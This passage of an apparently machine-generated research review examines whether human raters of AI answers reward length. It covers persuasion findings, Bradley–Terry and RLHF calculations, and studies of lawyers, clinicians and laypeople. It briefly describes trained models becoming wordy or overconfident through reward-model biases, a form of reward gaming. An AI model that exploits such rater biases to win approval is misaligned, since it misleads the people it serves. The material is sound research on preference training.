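Long answers also tend to repeat their main claim, which could make it seem truer. Repetition had much less effect on people who judged a statement's truth when they first read it, so repeating a claim should help an answer more when raters choose the more helpful answer than when they check accuracy. However, those experiments repeated statements across two lists, not within one text.

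### Prediction 3: Weak extra points help with raters who skim and hurt with careful ones

Petty and Cacioppo found in a 1984 experiment that adding weak arguments made a message more persuasive to people with little stake in the issue and less persuasive to people with a large one. The averaging formula can produce this pattern. If raters start from an impression of 5 that counts as much as one point, adding a point worth 5 to three points worth 9 lowers a careful rater's score from 8.0 to 7.4. A rater who skims and assumes that every point is worth 7 raises the score from 6.5 to 6.6. With these invented numbers, the weak point raises the average rating only if more than six in seven raters skim.

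When careful raters compare answers side by side, they may prefer the longer one, even though the averaging formula implies the opposite. In Krüger and colleagues' experiments on the presenter's paradox, people who saw both versions of an offer preferred the one with the extra. A careful rater might likewise reason that three good points and a mediocre one are better than three good points alone.

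Researchers could test this by randomly assigning raters little or plenty of time, and either one version of the answer or both. If the weak point had the same effect on hurried and unhurried raters, the prediction would be wrong. If it hurt the answer only when raters saw one version at a time, averaging would matter little in pairwise comparisons. Where the weak point appears should matter too, since raters who stop early won't read one at the end.

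### Prediction 4: Asking for reasons raises scrutiny but may increase dilution

Asking raters for reasons adds little time. In the study where a choice took 419 seconds, annotators who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds. Raters who expect to explain themselves should think harder and give less credit to padding that only repeats earlier points. But Tetlock and Boettger's students gave more weight to irrelevant details when they expected an interview. Raters might likewise look for meaning in an irrelevant paragraph, such as the history of a drug in an answer about its dose, which could narrow the gap between their ratings of a good answer and a mediocre one.

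The dilution part of this prediction is less certain than the part about scrutiny. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) notes that accountability did not change the size of the dilution effect in earlier studies of auditors, and Highhouse and colleagues found no dilution in their large study of grade predictions. The dilution part would be wrong if irrelevant paragraphs had the same effect whether or not raters had to give reasons, and the scrutiny part would be wrong if raters who had to give reasons liked padding as much as raters who didn't.

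Written reasons don't prove that a rater looked closely. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. For four of the pairs, the explanation page secretly showed each person the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice. They noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One person, shown the answer they had rejected about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised it as specific and accurate, although it wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet.

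When and how a company asks raters to explain their choices probably matters. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, predicted that people who know their audience's views will agree with them because it is easy, while people who have already committed themselves will mostly defend their position. Raters know from the guidelines what their employer values, so their reasons may just repeat the guidelines. If the company asks unexpectedly after they have chosen, they may only defend their choice. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, argue that accountability can reduce a bias, make it worse or have no effect, depending on the conditions.

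Raters should also have to explain every choice. If only a "much better" rating requires an explanation, some may choose "slightly better" to avoid the work. Similarly, participants in Beck and colleagues' study rejected fewer figures when they had to find the correct number for each one they rejected.

### Prediction 5: Effort counts for less when the rater knows a machine wrote the answer

Todasco and Cesare's readers assumed that an AI had needed only a few minutes to write a story, so raters who know that an AI wrote both answers have little reason to think the longer one took more work. If they prefer longer answers as strongly as they would prefer longer human writing, they are probably not treating length as a sign of effort.

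The labor illusion is evidence against this prediction, because people in those experiments credited a website with effort when they could watch it search. To test the prediction, researchers could show raters the same AI answer with a note saying the model had worked on it for either five seconds or two minutes. If raters scored the answer higher with the longer time, they would be giving credit for a machine's apparent work, and the prediction would be wrong or at least too broad. They might also reasonably expect an AI model to do better with more time.

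### How a small preference reaches the trained model

Raters' preferences matter even when they are slight, because training can magnify them. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a score gap of 0.20. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the behavior that training aims at, which implies that

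$$\text{new odds of the long answer} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(s_{\text{long}} - s_{\text{short}})/\beta}$$

$\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training and $\beta$ is 0.1, it will give the long one 88% of the time afterward. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the value Lamparth and colleagues used in their experiment, the odds would favor the long answer by more than 20,000 to one. Real training usually stops before this point, and scores can be on different scales. But Lamparth and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Singhal and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, in which training on preferences produced wordy models.

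Hiring more raters doesn't remove a preference that they share. If each rater has a 55% chance of choosing the longer answer, a majority of three will choose it 57% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 84% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that if psychological strain shifts many raters' choices in the same direction, the shift will survive averaging and can reach the trained model. The researchers haven't yet tested whether strain has this effect.

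Keeping only consistent raters doesn't fully solve the problem either, because someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often form their preferences on the spot, although clear differences in quality probably produce stable ones. When they removed the least consistent raters from data on harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. A company's choice of whom to exclude can therefore change what its model learns.

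Raters are only one source of a trained model's preference for length. Wu trained reward models on data in which a growing share of the choices had been reversed at random. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original data to 0.39 when half the choices were reversed. At that point the data contained no information about what people preferred, so that correlation must have come from the model or the training method.

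Correcting for length can make a model more confident but less accurate on some tasks. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers, its average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). Its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher.

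They call this *reward bias substitution*. None of the 30 published studies of such corrections that they reviewed reported enough evidence to rule it out. They recommend testing the answers a model gives after training, and measuring confidence and flattery as well as length.

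## Do people who rate AI answers behave as predicted?

People are more confident in an AI answer when it comes with a longer explanation, even when the length has no bearing on whether the answer is right. Lawyers who compared AI-written legal documents mostly chose the better one, except when researchers had made it the shorter one. Both results fit the older research on length. But the five predictions also cover when length should matter and to whom, and experiments on AI answers have hardly tested those conditions. In most studies, the longer answers also differed in content.

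### Longer explanations and confidence

In the most direct experiment on length, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate the probability that an AI model's answer was right, based only on the question, the answer and the model's explanation. Some got trivia questions, and others got exam questions that few people can answer without specialist knowledge.

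In one part of the study, with 179 people, the researchers had the models write short, medium and long explanations, each worded with low, medium or high confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. This extra confidence was unjustified, because the model chose its answer before writing the explanation, and a longer explanation could not make the answer more accurate.

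The researchers also measured the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer), which readers couldn't see. With ordinary explanations, people overestimated the model's accuracy, which was only 50% to 63% on the questions they saw. When the wording of an explanation matched the model's confidence, people's estimates of its accuracy improved, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident wording can therefore become a valid cue if developers tie it to the model's confidence.

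Longer explanations usually contain more reasons as well as more words, so this experiment can't show which of the two raised people's confidence. Participants also judged one answer at a time, while annotators usually choose between two.

### Explanations can make wrong answers more convincing

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether having an explanation changes what people believe. In their preregistered experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from an AI system called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared in advance. Participants did not know that Theta was right half the time. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

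| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations, people agreed more often with wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by about 5 points when it was wrong, but the researchers did not report a reliable difference between these increases. When answers included an explanation, people rated the justification almost the same for right answers (5.52 out of 7) and wrong ones (5.51).

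Links to sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. This difference may arise because careful people are more likely to open links.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with the contradictory explanations, and so gave the wrong answer, 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the other wrong explanations. The contradictions were accidental, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways too.

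An explanation can also persuade without being longer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from the AI model GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style, and the three styles were similar in length.

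People followed the AI more often when it gave an explanation, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations did not make their decisions more accurate ($p$ = 0.44), even though they learned after each decision whether they had been right, which annotators rarely do.

### Does seeing the model's reasoning help?

Some AI models write out their working, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether a trace helps people judge an answer they can't check. They gave 125 people with a high school education eight problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI's answers were right for four problems and wrong for four. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

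The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25, which saw different material alongside the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| A summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
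| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. People who read it therefore judged answers as accurately (60.4%) as those who read arguments on both sides. The results for one-sided arguments support the conclusion better, since these arguments also raised acceptance of wrong answers, though only by about four points.

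Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgments, so a gap of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

Participants' ratings of helpfulness fit the researchers' conclusion better. When people found the trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. Their ratings were therefore a poor guide to whether a trace had helped them judge the answer. This matters for annotation because companies often ask raters which answer was more helpful.

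### Is there a best length for catching errors?

A long explanation could help readers find a mistake by showing more of the reasoning, or it could hide the mistake among more text. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI-written solutions to reasoning questions. The solutions ran from 42 to 150 words, and in seven of them the researchers had deliberately put a wrong conclusion after sound reasoning.

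Friedman and colleagues then sorted the solutions into three groups by length. People caught an estimated 25% of the wrong conclusions in the short group, 54% in the medium group and 31% in the long group. When the conclusion was right, they judged it correctly 71% to 81% of the time.

This is weak evidence for the researchers' expectation that medium length would work best. The three groups had only seven wrong solutions in total, so one obvious mistake could explain the medium group's higher figure. The researchers also did not write the same solution at three lengths, so the medium ones may have been easier for other reasons. The margins of error are wide, at 13% to 42% for the short group and 36% to 71% for the medium one.

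The low detection rate is more informative than the differences between lengths. The participants earned $70 an hour, and each planted conclusion contradicted the reasoning just above it, yet they missed most of the errors in the short and long solutions. Kim and colleagues' participants also accepted most of the self-contradictory explanations.

### Lawyers comparing legal documents

In *JudgmentBench*, 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience compared pairs of documents that an AI model had written for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for jurors. The researchers asked the model to write each document to an intermediate, good or excellent standard. The excellent documents were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones, and the longer document was the better one in 99.3% of comparisons.

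A lawyer who always chose the longer document would therefore have been right almost every time. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* chose the better document only 66.9% of the time, so they weren't simply following length. They also chose the better document about as often when the lengths differed by fewer than 337 words (64.0%) as when they differed by more than 961 (65.7%).

Some of the apparent mistakes may not have been mistakes. The researchers counted a document as better if they had asked the model to write it to a higher standard, and the differences could be subtle. When they asked another AI model to compare excellent and good documents, it chose the excellent one in only 69 of 100 pairs.

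The researchers then reversed the lengths. For 300 of the original pairs, they had the model write a new version of the weaker document that was longer than the excellent one by about as many words as the old version had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers compared the new pairs. They chose the excellent document in 43.7% of them, down from 70.3% of the original pairs. The uncertainty range for this 26.7-point drop is 11 to 41 points.

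A simple model estimates how much of the original preference came from length. Let $L$ be the advantage of being longer and $Q$ the advantage from everything else. Then

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving these gives $L$ = 13.3 points and $Q$ = 7.0 points. By this estimate, an excellent document would beat a weaker one of the same length only 57% of the time, and length accounts for about two-thirds of the margin by which the lawyers' original preference exceeded chance.

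The researchers warn that this does not isolate the effect of length. A model that has to write several hundred more words may add useful analysis, and rewriting may have changed the weaker document's quality in other ways. The result could therefore show that lawyers like length, extra analysis, or both.

The lawyers' speed suggests that they did not read everything. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, and half of the pairs differed by about 600 words or more. Reading a 600-word document and a 1,200-word document takes about seven minutes at 250 words a minute. Each lawyer saw every document in two comparisons, so the new reading would average about three and a half minutes per comparison, still well above 1.9. They may have skimmed, as the online workers in the study of reading behavior did.

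This also affects the project's main finding, that comparing documents works better than scoring them against a checklist. Comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and checklist scores 54.2%, although scoring took more than twice as long. Because the better documents were also longer, any method that lets length influence judgments would look more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that length may explain part of the gap.

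### Clinicians comparing medical answers

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analyzed 26,804 choices that more than 736 clinicians made between answers from 13 AI models. The preferred answers were longer on average than the rejected ones. For about 5,200 of the choices, the same clinicians also scored both answers for harmlessness and accuracy, so the researchers could compare the choices with the scores.

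| Score of the preferred answer compared with the rejected one | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 54% | 61% |
| The same | 42% | 37% |
| Lower | 4% | 2% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasize that the preferred answer was no more harmless than the other in 46% of cases and no more accurate in 39%. Almost all of those cases were ties, so clinicians had to choose on some other basis. When the scores differed, clinicians preferred the more harmless answer about 93% of the time and the more accurate one about 97%. The paper's title therefore overstates the conflict between preference and safety.

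These percentages may make the clinicians' choices look better than they were, because someone who likes an answer may also score it as safer. A better test would have one group of clinicians choose answers and another group score them.

The researchers also report that length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. They call all three surface features, but a clinician who rates an answer as more complete is at least partly judging its content.

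Rankings of whole models are a stronger reason for concern. Clinicians' choices ranked GPT-OSS 120B first and Gemini 2.5 Flash second, although 18.0% of GPT-OSS 120B's harmlessness ratings were failing, compared with 7.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. But the models did not all answer the same questions, so some of this difference may come from harder cases.

### Separating length from content

Preference data can't easily show whether people like length itself, because a longer answer usually says more. Padding peer reviews by hand was one way to separate length from content. Chen and colleagues offer a statistical clue from people who rated AI answers from 1 to 100. When different models answered the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after controlling for which model wrote it. Length was more strongly linked to the scores than any other feature they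 measured.

The link fell to 1.84 points when people rated two answers from the same model later in a conversation. Two answers from one model probably differ less in what they cover, so much of the original link may have come from content. Later turns differ from opening ones in other ways, so the comparison isn't exact.

Raters in the same data saw longer answers as more factual and informative. Chen and colleagues did not check whether they were, so this impression may or may not be accurate. In written comments, at least 24% of raters asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when rating other answers.

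An answer that people rate highly may not be the one that helps them most. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding. Concrete elaboration was associated with more understanding, even after accounting for length. The tutor may write more when a student is badly confused, so longer replies may be a result of the confusion rather than a cause. The researchers call for experiments that vary length and elaboration separately.

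To isolate the effect of length, an experiment has to keep the claims the same and change only the wording. Researchers could choose 100 questions in law and medicine and list five true claims that answer each one. They would copy each list and make one important claim in the copy false. From both versions of each list, they would write a short answer that states every claim once, and a long answer that makes the same claims in more words, with no new reasons, examples or caveats. People who had not seen the lists would write down the claims they found in each text, and the researchers would discard any text whose claims did not match its list.

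This gives four answers to each question. Both specialists and laypeople would compare pairs of these answers, and no one would see more than one pair per question.

| Pair | What the choice measures |
|---|---|
| Long and right, short and right | Preference for length alone |
| Short and right, short and wrong | Ability to recognize the error |
| Long and right, short and wrong | Length and correctness pulling together |
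| Long and wrong, short and right | Length and correctness pulling apart |

Suppose laypeople choose the longer of two answers 80% of the time when only the longer one is correct, and 45% of the time when only the shorter one is correct. In the Bradley–Terry formula, these choices correspond to score gaps of 1.39 and −0.20 in favor of the longer answer. If the effects of length and correctness add, length raises an answer's score by half the sum of the gaps (0.59) and correctness raises it by half the difference (0.79). The longer of two equally correct answers would then win 64% of the time, and the correct one of two equally long answers would win 69% of the time. The pairs that differ only in length or only in correctness would show whether these estimates are right.

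Repeating the calculation for specialists would show whether knowing the subject leads raters to give less weight to length, more weight to correctness, or both. Researchers could also add a long version with helpful definitions and examples, to separate the effect of padding from that of elaboration.

### The five predictions

No published experiment on AI answers appears to test any of the five predictions as a whole. The table gives a verdict on each.

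| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Length counts for more when the rater knows little | Untested |
| 2. A long answer does best when it is also easy to read | Untested |
| 3. Weak extra points help with raters who skim and hurt with careful ones | Untested, with indirect support for the first half |
| 4. Asking for reasons raises scrutiny but may increase dilution | Untested |
| 5. Effort counts for less when the rater knows a machine wrote the answer | Untested |

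On the first prediction, the lawyers' results show that longer text can influence people despite their professional knowledge, though the lawyers may have been responding to the added analysis rather than the length. The results don't show whether laypeople would be influenced more. Palod and colleagues recorded how familiar each person was with each problem. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, 47% of judgments were correct when they saw only the answer and 59% when they also saw the reasoning trace. Among people who said they knew the answer, 80% were correct with the answer alone and 64% with the trace as well.

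Taken at face value, the results show that the trace helped people who knew little and misled people who knew more. But each group had only about 200 judgments, split across three levels of familiarity, and the researchers did not assign familiarity at random. Unlike padding, a trace may also contain information that someone who can't solve the problem needs.

Chen and colleagues' data are only slightly relevant to the second prediction. Longer answers and more coherent ones both received higher ratings, but they did not report whether the link between length and ratings was stronger for more coherent answers. Their measure of coherence also counted defects such as cut-off or repetitive text, so it isn't the same as a measure of plain wording.

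The results for the reversed legal documents fit the first half of the third prediction, because lawyers who worked quickly often chose a longer document that was meant to be weaker. But the researchers did not control how long the lawyers took, and the added material may not have been weak. Nobody appears to have set a time limit for people comparing AI answers of different lengths.

For the fourth prediction, Friedman and colleagues' participants wrote a brief reason for every judgment and still missed many planted errors. They might have missed even more without that requirement, but the study had no comparison group without it. Written reasons may also fail to reveal the influence of length. Chen and colleagues found that the reasons people gave for their choices matched the qualities they perceived, such as being factual, more closely than they matched measurable features. A rater drawn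 to a longer answer might therefore honestly say they chose it because it was informative.

Steyvers and colleagues' experiments bear on the fifth prediction. Participants knew that an AI model had written the explanations, and longer ones still raised their confidence. Length can therefore influence people even when they have little reason to think the writer worked hard. The experiments don't show whether effort would matter more for a human writer, because nobody saw the same explanations attributed to a person. Marusich and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which telling people that a text was AI-generated lowered their trust in it.
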